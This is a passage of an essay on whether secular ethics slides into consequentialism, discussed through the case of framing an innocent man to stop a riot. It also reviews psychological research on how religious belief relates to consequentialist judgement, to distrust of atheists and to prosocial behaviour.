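An official who is sure of her facts may call this rule worship, as Smart did. Rule consequentialists can answer that it is arrogant to think oneself less prone to error than everyone else, an argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in a parallel case about a surgeon. The official might reply that she would let anyone who really knew the facts break the rule, but people who only think they know them would use that permission too.

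Hooker's code has an exception for disasters. Ten deaths may be too few to trigger it, and he could argue that the exception should not extend to framing people. But if the riot would kill a million, it is hard to believe that the best code would still forbid framing someone to prevent it. Rule consequentialism therefore gives the answer most people want in the original case, but it does not make the prohibition absolute.

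### "A corrupt mind"

Anscombe thought the question should not be up for debate. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* she distinguished acts that are unjust only in normal circumstances from acts that are unjust in any. Failing to repay a debt and taking a neighbour's machine are normally unjust, but you might justly take the machine to divert a flood. Having a court punish a man for something he clearly did not do is unjust whatever the circumstances. She wrote that if someone thinks in advance that such an act might be an option, "I do not want to argue with him; he shows a corrupt mind." She was gentler about someone who considers it while facing a mob, calling him only "a normally tempted human being".

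When she read the paper aloud, someone raised the case of a government that must execute an innocent man or face a hydrogen bomb war. She objected that such examples always allow only two courses of action, whereas a real government might pretend to agree and then arrange for the man to escape. Governments would do well to look for such alternatives, but her objection doesn't settle what a government should do if it can't arrange an escape.

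Frey (2020), in *Revisiting Modern Moral Philosophy*, argues that the need for absolute prohibitions unifies Anscombe's paper. The issue was also a practical one for her. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *G. E. M. Anscombe (1919—2001)*, she opposed the use of atomic weapons at the end of the Second World War. In 1956 she tried to stop Oxford from giving an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered their use. Truman's defenders said the bombs had saved more people than they killed.

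An obvious objection is that refusing to frame the man also leads to deaths. Anscombe's answer depends on the difference between intending a result and merely foreseeing it. She blamed Sidgwick for erasing this difference by treating every foreseen result as intended. In her view, people are responsible for the bad consequences of their bad acts, but not for the bad consequences of their good ones. The official who refuses foresees ten deaths but doesn't intend them, and it is the rioters who kill.

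John Paul II (1993) taught something very similar in *Veritatis Splendor*, an encyclical to the Catholic bishops. He held that the morality of an act depends first on its "object", meaning what the person is choosing to do. Here the official would be choosing to condemn an innocent man. Saving ten people is her further purpose, and the consequences are part of the circumstances, which can make a bad act less grave but can't make it good. John Paul II cited Aquinas on the man who robs to feed the poor, and Saint Paul's condemnation of those who would do evil so that good may come. He called some acts "intrinsically evil" and quoted a list from the Second Vatican Council that includes genocide, torture, slavery and arbitrary imprisonment.

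The encyclical rejects consequentialism by name, partly on the grounds that nobody can work out all the effects of an act. But John Paul II also defended absolute norms by their benefits to society. He argued that they protect everyone equally, "the master of the world or the 'poorest of the poor'", and that only norms without exceptions could guarantee a just and peaceful life together. A rule consequentialist could agree with much of this, but would give up a norm that turned out to do more harm than good, whereas John Paul II would have kept it.

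### Catholics who weighed

His main targets were other Catholics. From the 1960s, moral theologians such as Peter Knauer, Josef Fuchs and Richard McCormick developed a view called proportionalism. They argued that a surgeon who amputates a leg to save the patient's life does harm but nothing wrong, because he has a proportionate reason. They called harms such as death, pain and the loss of property "pre-moral" evils. These are bad, but in their view nobody can say that causing one is *morally* wrong without knowing why the person did it and what else was at stake. They accepted that murder is always wrong, but only because people don't call a killing "murder" unless they already think it unjustified.

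The encyclical distinguishes this view from consequentialism. It describes consequentialists as judging an act solely by calculating its foreseeable results, and proportionalists as looking at the proportion between its good and bad effects. It rejects both views because neither can forbid any specific kind of act in advance. Many proportionalists protested that they had never held the view it described. McCormick, for example, thought killing an innocent person to appease a mob would fail his test, because giving in to extortion undermines the freedom that protects everyone's life. His reasoning sounds much like the rule consequentialist's argument about courts.

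Proportionalism had a substantial following. The foreword to *Splendor of Truth*, an edition of the encyclical, says it was "all the rage" when the foreword's writer was at university and seminary. When the encyclical appeared, newspapers published both supporters and critics, and Catholic World Report's *The Truth is Still Splendid* notes that each side included Catholics and non-Catholics.

The encyclical did not settle the matter either. Irrazábal (2025), in *Moral Law and Pastoral Praxis*, finds a deep tension between John Paul II, who refused to let priests make exceptions for hard cases, and Pope Francis, who wrote that no general rule can cover every situation. Francis's 2018 exhortation on holiness covers much of the same ground as the encyclical but never quotes it. Irrazábal hopes that *Dignitas Infinita*, a later Vatican declaration that unconditionally condemns violations of human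 dignity, can reconcile the two approaches. These quarrels have mostly been about sex and marriage, and hardly any of the participants would have framed the man. Still, a believer who asks whether any act is wrong regardless of its results will get different answers from different theologians.

### The man who pays

Many atheists also think that consequentialists go wrong here. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls objected that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons. It is sensible to have a tooth out to avoid a month of toothache, because the person who suffers is the one who benefits. Utilitarians apply the same reasoning to a whole society, as if it were one person. But the man who is hanged gets nothing in return for his death, even if it saves ten other people.

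A utilitarian can reply with Harsanyi's lottery, in which none of the eleven people whose lives are at stake knows which of the eleven he is. Each has a 10 in 11 chance of dying if the official refuses to frame the man, and a 1 in 11 chance if she frames him. All eleven would want her to do it, so the utilitarian can claim to have considered each of them separately. This is a good reply, but in the actual case the man knows who he is. Also, people choosing how their courts should work for the rest of their lives would probably forbid framing, for the reasons rule consequentialists give.

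Bernard Williams's objection, published in 1973, is about the person who acts. Jim, a botanist on an expedition, arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty Indians. As a guest's privilege, the captain offers to let Jim shoot one of them and free the rest. If Jim refuses, the soldiers will shoot all twenty. The prisoners beg him to accept. Williams thought that Jim probably should, but he objected that utilitarians find the answer obvious and ignore whether Jim or the captain would be the killer. If people have to drop their deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans change which action has the best consequences, Williams argued, they lose their integrity, because their actions no longer come from what they care about.

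The framing case is worse than Jim's, because Jim's victim would have died anyway and the framed man would not. Someone could therefore tell Jim to shoot and still forbid the official to fake the evidence. Some people who talk about integrity do care more about their own innocence than about ten other people's lives, as a consequentialist may suspect. But it would be hard to rely on someone who was ready to recalculate every commitment, and a consequentialist has reason to care about that.

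Suppose the crowd would accept the official herself as the murderer. She could confess and hang, saving the ten without sacrificing an innocent man against his will. If her life would do no more good than his, an act consequentialist must say this is her duty. Critics think the theory demands too much, and not only in extreme cases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the writer wants new shoes for $100, although the old pair is still usable and the money could save a life. Under act consequentialism, buying the shoes would be wrong, and so would spending most evenings watching television.

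Singer and Kagan accept that people ought to give up far more than they do. Others change the theory. Satisficing consequentialists require only results that are good enough, while scalar consequentialists rank acts as better or worse without classifying them as right or wrong. The scalar version makes the theory less demanding, but it does so by no longer specifying what the official must do.

Religious morality can be just as demanding. John Paul II praised the martyrs, who died rather than commit a single forbidden act, and Jesus told a rich young man to sell everything he had. But a prohibition requires people to die only when someone forces them to choose between death and the forbidden act, and the Church has generally treated selling everything as a path to perfection, not a duty for everyone. Act consequentialism makes no exception for people who want an ordinary life.

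### The bandit's mercy

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Most acts, Lenman argued, affect who meets whom and which children are born, and those children's acts have further effects for as long as there are people. These unknown effects are far larger than the ones anybody can foresee. The official might save ten lives today and cause a war in 300 years. So if only the total matters, nobody has any idea what they ought to do.

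The usual reply is to judge acts by their *expected* results. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out that a person often has no more reason to think that an act will lead to some distant disaster than that the alternative will. If *X* is how bad the disaster would be, the two possibilities cancel out (½ × *X* − ½ × *X* = 0), and the foreseeable effects decide the comparison. She calls this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, there are real arguments on both sides about which act the unforeseen effects will favour, and no clear way to weigh them. Saving children from malaria, for example, may affect the size of the population, and people disagree about whether that is good.

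In *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, Friederich (2025) tries to reduce the harder problem by distinguishing causes that work in most conditions, as a light switch does, from those that produce an effect only because countless other things happened to be in place. He thinks people can ignore effects of the second kind of cause, such as the bandit's. Effects that occur regularly can be studied. The charity evaluator GiveWell, for instance, looked at four ways giving out bednets might backfire, including insecticide resistance and damage to local markets, and concluded that none was likely to outweigh the benefits.

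This helps more with bednets than with the official's choice. She can ignore the framed man's descendants, but not how a fraud might affect the courts or how giving in might influence the next mob. Nobody has run trials on those effects, so her cluelessness is complex where it matters most. But *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) argues on statistical grounds that some *patterns* of action tend to have better results even if nobody can trace the effects of a single act. People know much more about what happens in countries with honest courts than about what would follow from one secret hanging, which gives her a reason to follow the rule.

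Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, propose setting aside the people whose interests we are clueless about and deciding on behalf of the rest. Most people already do this, but one of the proposal's two versions can recommend an option that turns out worse whatever happens. Both versions can rank three options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, although Kollin and colleagues show how someone with such a ranking could avoid a series of choices that leaves them worse off. Impartial Partially (2026), a pseudonymous writer, develops the idea in *Bottom-Up Bracketing* by considering each person in turn. DiGiovanni (2026), one of the inventors of bracketing, still presses the original worry in *Cluelessness*, which sets out a new version of the argument and invites criticism.

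Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, raises a deeper doubt about whether it makes sense to speak of *the* consequences an act would have had until the end of history. If the official frames the man, there may be no fact about exactly how many people the crowd would otherwise have killed. Judging acts by their expected results avoids some of this difficulty, since it requires only probabilities.

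A reply to Lenman, also titled *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that what matters doesn't depend on whether anyone can keep track of it. Distant suffering is bad even if nobody can predict it. This defends consequentialism as a theory of what matters, but someone who has given up the Ten Commandments also needs guidance on what to do.

Opponents of consequentialism face a version of the problem too. Friederich mentions an argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that anyone who thinks it wrong to cause serious harm should hardly ever leave the house, because even a short drive will change who is born and so, eventually, who is murdered. Anscombe could avoid this conclusion by saying that the driver intends none of this.

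### Accept it, forbid it or count it

Some consequentialists accept that the official should frame the man if the facts are as described. J. J. C. Smart did so unhappily, hoping that such a case would never arise. Singer thinks people's horror at framing him is poor evidence that it is wrong, because their moral reactions developed in ordinary situations, where framing people does nothing but harm. Kagan argued in *The Limits of Morality* (1989) that nobody has adequately explained why it would be wrong to do harm to prevent greater harm. Accepting the framing leaves the social-benefit justification of morality intact, since benefits decide everything, but it is also the answer most likely to alarm other people.

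Rule consequentialists keep the justification too, but their ban on framing an innocent person depends on facts about courts and crowds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the worry that a rule allowing slavery might sometimes have the best results. Rule consequentialists can reply that this is wildly unlikely, and they are surely right. But most people are certain that framing is wrong without having any evidence about how rules affect society, which suggests their certainty has another source.

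A consequentialist could also count injustice as bad in itself. Suppose hanging an innocent man is as bad as his death plus *w* further deaths. If the rioters' ten killings count only as deaths, the official should refuse to frame him when 1 + *w* is more than 10, so *w* has to be more than 9. But the rioters' victims are innocent too. If killing them is equally unjust, refusing is as bad as 10 × (1 + *w*) deaths, which is ten times as bad as framing him, however large *w* is. A consequentialist could insist that judicial murder is worse than other murder, but then she ought to frame one man to stop another official from framing two.

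To avoid this, some consequentialists make value relative to the person who acts. For the official, a killing by her is worse than ten by other people, although an observer may rank them the other way round. This view gives the right answer in the original case but fails if her own earlier lies started the riot, because then all eleven deaths would be her doing. It also gives up the single shared aim that Parfit admired in consequentialism. If each official cares most about her own record, they can all end up with worse records, like the parents who each saved their own child's wrist.

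Of the three answers, this one most weakens the social-benefit justification. If an injustice is bad apart from any harm it does to anyone, then cooperative norms are no longer justified only by their benefits to people. That may be true, but Anscombe could fairly claim to have made the point earlier.

### What an absolute ban costs

Absolute prohibitions can be harder to apply than they look. Anscombe suggested pretending to condemn the man and then letting him escape, but this means lying to the public, and Augustine and Kant thought lying was always wrong too. In 2000, English judges had to decide whether surgeons could separate conjoined baby twins. The operation would kill the weaker twin at once, but without it both would die within months. The Catholic Archbishop of Westminster argued against the operation, but the judges allowed it, and the stronger twin survived. People who agreed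 that killing the innocent is always wrong disagreed about whether the surgeons would be killing anyone intentionally.

The list of forbidden acts can change too. Slavery is on John Paul II's list, but in 1866 the Vatican's Holy Office held that slavery as such was not contrary to natural or divine law. Some items, such as "degrading conditions of work", are so vague that applying them takes about as much judgement as weighing consequences.

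Prohibitions seldom conflict, because a person can usually obey all of them at once by doing nothing. The official has also sworn to protect the town, but Catholic moralists hold that circumstances can limit a positive duty like this. Conflicts can arise as more prohibitions are added. If lying and betraying the innocent are both always wrong, someone hiding an innocent fugitive may be unable to avoid doing one or the other when the police ask a direct question and silence would give the fugitive away.

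The largest cost is that an absolute ban holds however many people die. Many secular opponents of consequentialism can't accept this, and say that killing one person to save five is wrong but killing one to save a million is not. Consequentialists then ask where the line is, and nobody has found a place for it that doesn't look arbitrary. (Act consequentialists put it wherever the benefits exceed the costs, which in the official's case is at two lives.)

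Anscombe described a believer who says "It can't do me any good to go against his law" and leaves it to God to determine how that will turn out to be true. She therefore did not need to set a point at which bad consequences would justify breaking that law. An atheist can also refuse to frame an innocent man when ten others will suffer for it, but has to do so without expecting anyone to make it up to them.

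## Do non-religious people judge by consequences, and do others trust them?

Psychologists have put questions like the official's to thousands of people who have never studied philosophy. On average, non-believers are a little more willing than believers to judge actions by their consequences. The difference is small, and non-believers who are consequentialists in a philosopher's sense are much rarer than people who distrust non-believers.

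### Believers and disbelievers

In 2014 Jared Piazza and Paulo Sousa published a questionnaire about acts that many people think wrong, such as killing, torture, treason and abortion. Respondents say whether each act is never permissible, permissible if it does more good than harm, or obligatory if it does more good than harm. An act consequentialist would always choose "obligatory". Piazza and Sousa found that religious people and political conservatives both leaned towards "never permissible". Religious people were also more likely to condemn breaches of taboo that harmed nobody.

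Ståhl (2021), in *The amoral atheist?*, gave the same questionnaire to 1,060 Americans and 1,002 Swedes. About half the people in each country believed in God. Disbelievers gave more consequentialist answers in both countries, but belief explained only 3.5 per cent of the variation in scores (a correlation of about 0.19). Predicting a person's score from their belief alone barely improved on guessing the average. Taking political views into account made little difference.

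The same survey found a larger gap in concern for loyalty, authority and sanctity, which disbelievers cared about considerably less than believers did. Belief explained about 11 per cent of the variation in this concern. The two groups cared almost equally about harm and fairness. In two smaller American surveys, Ståhl also asked people how far they would behave unethically to get ahead, and religious and non-religious people gave much the same answers. Overall, disbelievers differed from believers more in how many things they thought wrong than in how readily they weighed one harm against another.

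### Caring about results, or minding the rule less

Someone who would sacrifice one person to save five may care a lot about the five or little about the one. People with psychopathic traits accept such sacrifices more often than others do, probably not out of concern for the five. Some people are also reluctant to act at all, and in the usual dilemmas a person can obey the rule against killing by doing nothing, so a refusal may reflect that reluctance rather than commitment to the rule.

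The CNI model, named for consequences, norms and inaction, separates these three influences. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reviews 67 studies that used the model, with 16,532 participants. Researchers write each dilemma in four versions. In one dilemma, you run a hospital in a developing country, and a foreign student there has caught a contagious virus. The table shows the four versions, with invented percentages of people in two groups who say they would act.

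| Would you... | Does acting do more good than harm? | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| give her a drug that stops the virus spreading but kills her, if the virus kills children and old people? | Yes | 40% | 40% |
| give her the same drug, if the virus only causes stomach cramps? | No | 20% | 40% |
| send her home for treatment that will save her life, at the risk of spreading stomach cramps? | Yes | 80% | 60% |
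| send her home for the same treatment, at the risk of spreading a virus that kills children and old people? | No | 60% | 60% |

Older studies used only questions like the first, which the two groups answer the same way. Their answers to the other questions show that they think differently. People in the first group are 20 percentage points more likely to act when acting does more good than harm, so their sensitivity to consequences, *C*, is 0.2. The second group's answers don't depend on the consequences, so their *C* is 0.

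In the first two versions a rule forbids killing the student, and in the last two a rule requires saving her. Moving from one rule to the other raises the first group's willingness to act by 40 points. Consequences have already settled 20 per cent of their answers, so the model measures this effect against the remaining 80 per cent, and their sensitivity to norms, *N*, is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. For the second group it is 0.2. When neither consequences nor norms settle the matter, people in both groups act half the time, so their preference for inaction, *I*, is 0.5. The share who say yes to the first question is

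*C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*)

which comes to 0.4 for both groups. The first group says yes partly because it cares about results, while the second says yes only because it cares less about the rule.

Religious people may refuse such sacrifices because they give less weight to consequences, and not, as psychologists used to assume, because they are more attached to rules. In four American studies with 723 participants, the more religious participants were less sensitive to consequences but about as sensitive to norms as everyone else. In a study of 461 Iranian students, the more religious ones were less sensitive to norms.

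These results are suggestive, but the evidence is thin. When Gawronski and Ng pooled the studies, the correlation between religiosity and sensitivity to consequences was −0.18, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). The correlation with sensitivity to norms was −0.10 and could easily be due to chance. The dilemmas also cover only norms about harming and helping people. A believer could be no stricter than an atheist about killing but much stricter about sex, worship or obedience to parents, as Ståhl's results on authority and sanctity suggest.

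### Two halves of utilitarianism

Sacrificial dilemmas also leave out most of what utilitarians care about. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) point out that utilitarianism departs from ordinary morality in two ways. It permits *instrumental harm*, such as pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five others. It also demands *impartial beneficence*, caring as much about a stranger on another continent as about oneself or one's family. A psychopath may be willing to push the man but is unlikely to give a tenth of his income to fight malaria.

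Kahane and colleagues wrote a questionnaire to measure acceptance of instrumental harm and support for impartial beneficence separately. They found that among ordinary people, holding one attitude did not predict holding the other. Those who accepted instrumental harm tended to have less empathy and more psychopathic traits. Those who favoured impartial beneficence tended to have more empathy, to identify with the whole of humanity, and to be more religious. The two attitudes went together only in a sample of moral philosophers.

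So religious people are less utilitarian than others in one respect and more so in another. They are less willing to do harm for the greater good, such as pushing a man off a bridge to save several others, but they agree more with the impartial standard that Berkeley derived from God's goodness and Singer defends without God.

But people don't always apply the principles they endorse. Gawronski and Ng combined six studies that used both this questionnaire and the four-version dilemmas, and found that neither attitude predicted greater sensitivity to consequences. People who approved of instrumental harm in general were much less sensitive to norms (a correlation of −0.44). When they say that the greater good can justify harm, they may mostly be expressing a weak objection to harm.

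### Few consequentialists

None of these correlations shows that non-believers have replaced religion with consequentialism. Even among academic philosophers, who know the theory and mostly leaned towards atheism in a 2020 survey, only about three in ten accepted or leaned towards consequentialism. Kahane and colleagues doubt that more than a few people outside philosophy, if any, are full utilitarians. They note that the median British donor gives £168 a year to charity, while many effective altruists pledge a tenth of their salary, which would be about £2,700 for someone on a median salary. People who agree with utilitarian principles in the abstract also tend to accept principles that conflict with them.

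The questionnaires can also misclassify people. A critic of consequentialism who makes an exception when a million lives are at stake might give one of Piazza and Sousa's consequentialist answers, and a well-trained follower of Hare might answer "never".

Ståhl's disbelievers do not represent religiously unaffiliated Americans as a whole, because he left out everyone who didn't know whether God exists. According to *Religious 'Nones' in America* (Alper, 2024), 28 per cent of American adults have no religious affiliation, a group that includes atheists, agnostics and people who describe their religion as "nothing in particular".

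The surveys also don't show that losing one's faith makes one more consequentialist. Ståhl thinks disbelief alone is unlikely to have this effect, because it doesn't provide other values to replace religious ones. He expected the causes of disbelief, such as a habit of analytic thinking or a childhood among people who made few sacrifices for their religion, to explain the difference between believers and disbelievers. But these factors, together with a measure of empathy, explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in consequentialist thinking, so most of that difference remains unexplained.

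### Can you be good without God?

Locke thought nobody could rely on an atheist's promise, and in much of the world most people still think morality requires belief in God. Evans (2026), in *In the U.S. and other countries, fewer people now say it's necessary*, reports on Pew Research Center surveys from 2025 that asked people in 25 countries whether it is necessary to believe in God to be moral and have good values. The share who said yes was 99 per cent in Indonesia, 94 per cent in Kenya and 85 per cent in India, but about a fifth in Germany and Britain and 10 per cent in Sweden.

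In the United States, 68 per cent said belief in God was not necessary to be moral, and 31 per cent said it was. In two polls in 2002, 47 and 58 per cent of Americans had called it necessary. The share calling it necessary has also fallen in many other countries, including Germany, where it dropped from 37 to 21 per cent in three years. It rose only in Indonesia, where it was already close to 100 per cent, and in India, where it was 70 per cent in 2013.

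The share of people who say morality requires belief in God can be much smaller than the share who believe. In Poland, 83 per cent of people believe in God, but only 16 per cent think belief is necessary for morality. Most Polish believers therefore agree with Bayle that an atheist can live decently.

### A teacher who kills

People's answers to pollsters may differ from what they assume when they aren't thinking about religion. In *Everything Is Permitted?*, Gervais (2014) tried to measure such assumptions in five online experiments with 1,152 Americans. In the first, participants read about a man who tortured animals as a boy and later killed five homeless people and buried them in his basement. They then chose whether he was more likely to be a teacher, or a teacher who also belonged to a particular group. The first answer is always at least as probable, because every teacher who belongs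 to the group is also a teacher. People tend to choose the second when the description reminds them of the group, so researchers can use this mistake to detect stereotypes.

Forty-nine per cent of participants chose the second option when it was a teacher who did not believe in God, compared with 21 per cent when the teacher was Christian, 10 per cent when Muslim and 2 per cent when Jewish. Each version had only 30 to 51 readers, so these figures are rough, but Gervais found the same pattern with other stories, including one about consensual incest that harmed nobody. Atheist participants also made the mistake more often about atheists than about other people.

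Gervais, Xygalatas and colleagues repeated the murder experiment with 3,256 people in 13 countries in *Global evidence of extreme intuitive moral prejudice against atheists* (2017). They estimated that 58 per cent of people would choose the unbelieving teacher and 30 per cent the religious one. The table shows their estimates beside Pew's results for the five countries in both.

| Country | Say belief in God is necessary to be moral | Choose the unbelieving teacher | Choose the religious teacher |
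|---|---|---|---|
| India | 85% | 77% | 34% |
| United States | 31% | 64% | 26% |
| Britain | 22% | 48% | 30% |
| Netherlands | 18% | 49% | 28% |
| Australia | 11% | 54% | 29% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because Pew surveyed representative samples years after the experiment, whose participants were mostly young and female. Still, hardly any Australians say that morality requires belief in God, but many seem to find an atheist murderer more plausible than a religious one. Finland was the only country with no clear difference between the two teachers, and in New Zealand the evidence of one was weak.

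Atheists again shared the prejudice, though it is less clear how strongly. In the statistical model, their estimated error rates were 52 per cent for the unbelieving teacher and 28 per cent for the religious one. When Gervais and colleagues analysed only the 553 participants who rated their belief in God at zero, the rates were 61 and 50 per cent, a much smaller gap. In follow-up experiments, people also linked atheists with a milder offence, leaving a restaurant without paying.

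The rarity of atheism doesn't seem to explain why people link it with murder. If people simply associated a rare characteristic with rare behaviour, they should also link atheism with unusual kindness. Dayer, Aswamenakul and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Intuitive moral bias favors the religiously faithful* by adding a man who looks after stray cats as a boy, and as an adult feeds homeless people and lets families sleep in his spare room. Among 744 Americans, 60 per cent chose the option that made him a believer and 4 per cent the one that made him an atheist. Among 358 New Zealanders, the figures were 49 and 5 per cent. The murder story gave the same result as before in America (64 per cent for the atheist, 18 for the believer), and this time there was a clear difference in New Zealand too (45 and 27 per cent).

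So the link between faith and kindness was stronger than the link between atheism and murder. Dayer and colleagues suggest that people may be prejudiced in favour of believers more than against atheists. Churches run many of the places that feed homeless people, however, which may have made the kind man seem religious. The distinction makes little difference to a lender choosing between two strangers, because if he thinks better of the believer, the atheist still doesn't get the loan. It matters more to atheists, who might gain trust by being visibly kind, without having to convince people that they aren't violent.

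In all these experiments, participants judged what sort of person fits a story, and none of them had to trust anyone. But polls on voting suggest that the stereotype has practical effects. Ståhl cites a 2019 poll in which at least 93 per cent of Americans said they would vote for a qualified presidential candidate who was black, Catholic or Jewish, and 60 per cent said they would vote for one who was an atheist.

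### Trusting people who calculate

Ståhl suggests that atheists' reputation may come partly from their slightly more consequentialist answers, since people regard consequentialists as less empathic. In 2016, Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett studied directly whether people trust consequentialists. Participants learned how another person had answered a moral dilemma, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to save five others, and rated those who refused to push him as more moral and trustworthy. They also played a game in which they could give money to a partner and hope to get some back. They gave more to partners who had refused, and expected more in return.

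People also put more trust in someone who had found it hard to sacrifice the man than in someone who had found it easy. If the man on the bridge had said he wanted to live, or was willing to die, they preferred a partner who respected his wishes, even if that meant pushing him. They seem to have been judging how the partner would treat them, since someone who overrides one man's wishes for the greater good might do the same to others.

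Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak explained in 2015 why it can make sense to avoid people who calculate. In their "cooperate without looking" model, a helper receives a sealed envelope that shows how tempting it would be to let his partner down. He decides whether to open it and then whether to help. The partner sees both decisions and chooses whether to stay.

Suppose both players gain 1 each time the helper helps, and the relationship has a 90 per cent chance of continuing after each round. It lasts ten rounds on average, so it is worth 10 to each. If the helper lets the partner down, the helper gains 2 in nine envelopes out of ten and 20 in the tenth, and the partner loses 20 in every case. A helper who opens the envelopes helps when the temptation is 2, which is less than the relationship is worth, and gives in when it is 20. The partner can then expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1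 per round and would do better to leave. If the helper always helps without opening the envelopes, the partner gains 1 per round and stays.

The helper gains from this too. If his partner will leave once the helper opens an envelope, he may as well take whatever is inside, which is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 on average. He gets 10 if he leaves the envelopes sealed. As with Gauthier's traders, this works only if other people can tell what sort of person he is.

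In 2016 Jillian Jordan and colleagues tested part of this idea with real money. Participants were more likely to help without checking the cost when others could see whether they had checked. Observers trusted people who helped without checking more than people who checked and then helped, and those who hadn't checked did return more money.

Unlike the selfish helper, a utilitarian counts his partner's loss of 20, so he would give in only when someone else stood to gain more than that. The partner would do well to stay if this happened in fewer than one round in 21, the point at which the gains from twenty rounds of help exactly cover the loss of 20. But the partner has to guess how often it will happen, much as Hodgson's critics had to guess what other people would do. Someone trained as Hare advised would leave the envelope sealed, so his partner wouldn't have to guess. Believers who keep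 their word only from fear of hell do open the envelope, but they expect to go to hell if they break it.

People's reactions to impartial beneficence depend on whom they are choosing. In experiments that Everett and other colleagues published in 2018, people preferred friends and spouses who put those close to them first, but had little or no such preference when choosing a political leader. In 2021 Everett and a large international team published a study of trust in leaders during the Covid-19 pandemic, with participants in 22 countries. Participants trusted leaders less if they accepted instrumental harm, for example by giving younger patients priority for scarce ventilators, and more if they favoured impartial beneficence, for example by sending medicine wherever in the world it would do the most good. Participants showed the same pattern when they voted for a leader to look after a charitable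 donation that the leader could have stolen.

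## Do people cooperate less without religion?

People who distrust atheists expect them to behave worse than believers. Researchers have tested this by asking whether religious people treat others better than non-religious people do, whether thinking about a watching god changes what people do, and whether a large society can hold together without belief in such a god. The answers could easily differ. For example, believers might treat others no better than atheists do, even if centuries of religious teaching helped to make both groups honest.

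### What people say they do

For *Morality in everyday life* (2014), Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues texted 1,252 adults five times a day for three days to ask about any moral or immoral act they had done, experienced, seen or heard about in the past hour. Religious participants reported doing good and bad things about as often as non-religious participants did. However, participants decided for themselves what counted as moral, and some may have been reluctant to report their own bad acts.

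*Religiosity predicts prosociality, especially when measured by self-report* (Kelly, Kramer and Shariff, 2024) combined almost 60 years of research on 811,663 people. More religious people behaved better on average, but the correlation was 0.15 when people described their own behaviour and 0.06 when researchers observed it. A correlation of 0.06 means that religiosity explains less than half of one per cent of the variation in behaviour.

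One explanation for the gap is that religious people exaggerate. Billingsley, Gomes and McCullough (2018) point out in *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers* that religious people tend to care more about making a good impression. Another is that experiments miss much of what religious people do. Most experiments observe a single decision about giving a few dollars to a stranger, so they miss regular help such as weekly visits to a sick neighbour. Both explanations are probably partly right. The observed difference is much too small to justify refusing someone a loan because they are an atheist.

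In 2019 Jean Decety and colleagues retracted a study that had favoured atheists. They had reported in 2015 that among roughly 1,200 children in six countries, those from religious homes shared fewer stickers with other children. Children share more in some countries than in others for many reasons, so the team needed to compare children within each country. They had numbered the countries, but their analysis treated the numbers as quantities instead of labels. Azim Shariff found the mistake. After correcting it, Decety's team concluded that a child's country explained several of the differences they had attributed to religion. They maintained that children in more religious households still shared a little less.

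### "She felt the spirit"

The best-known experiments on watching gods are in Shariff and Norenzayan's *God Is Watching You* (2007). Participants unscrambled ten short sentences, dropping one word from each, so that "felt she eradicate spirit the" became "she felt the spirit". For some participants, five of the sentences contained a religious word. Everyone then played the dictator game. Each participant received ten one-dollar coins, kept as many as they liked and left the rest for a stranger who would never learn their identity. Each group in the table had 25 people.

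| Experiment | What participants unscrambled | Average left for the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Nothing | $1.84 |
| Students | Sentences with words such as "God" and "prophet" | $4.22 |
| Townspeople | Neutral sentences | $2.56 |
| Townspeople | Sentences with words such as "police" and "jury" | $4.44 |
| Townspeople | Sentences with words such as "God" and "prophet" | $4.56 |

Reminders of police and courts increased generosity almost as much as reminders of God did. Among people given no reminder, believers were not significantly more generous than atheists. These results favor secular moralists, since they suggest that institutions such as courts can encourage generosity as religion has.

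The effect of the religious words has not replicated well. Gomes and McCullough repeated the experiment with 650 people, who left $4.49 after neutral sentences and $4.28 after religious ones. Shariff and Norenzayan replied that these people were already giving away nearly half the money, so there was little selfishness for the religious words to reduce.

Billingsley and colleagues designed two further experiments to answer this. They recruited 1,909 Americans online, where participants could feel sure of their anonymity, and in the second experiment they also let people take money from the stranger. The scrambled sentences still made no difference, even to believers. A less subtle reminder had a small effect: believers who spent five minutes writing about God and their religion gave slightly more than believers who wrote about the things in their homes. Non-believers were unaffected. Christians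 who saw God as angry and punishing did not respond more strongly than those who saw him as kind, which is surprising if fear of punishment produces the effect.

In 2016 Shariff and three colleagues combined 93 studies of religious reminders, covering 11,653 participants. They found that the reminders affected believers but had no reliable effect on non-religious people. In the 25 experiments that measured how people treated others, reminders improved behaviour by 0.27 standard deviations, or 0.18 after a correction for journals' preference for publishing experiments that find an effect. In Gomes and McCullough's game, 0.18 standard deviations would have been about 60 cents. Other researchers applied a different correction to the same data and could not distinguish the effect from zero.

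A famous related experiment also failed to replicate. In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported that students who had tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less on a puzzle test. When 25 laboratories repeated the experiment, recalling the commandments did not reduce cheating.

More recent researchers have used explicit prompts instead of subtle ones. Pasek, Shackleford and colleagues (2023), in *Thinking About God Encourages Prosociality Toward Religious Outgroups*, ran eight experiments with 4,753 Christians, Muslims, Hindus and Jews in the United States, Fiji, Israel and the West Bank. They asked participants to think about God before dividing money with a stranger. Gifts rose by 11 per cent, from about 38 to 42 per cent of the money, and the increase was the same for strangers of the same religion and of other religions. The request to think about God always came in the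 later rounds, so some of the increase could have come from playing the game repeatedly. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

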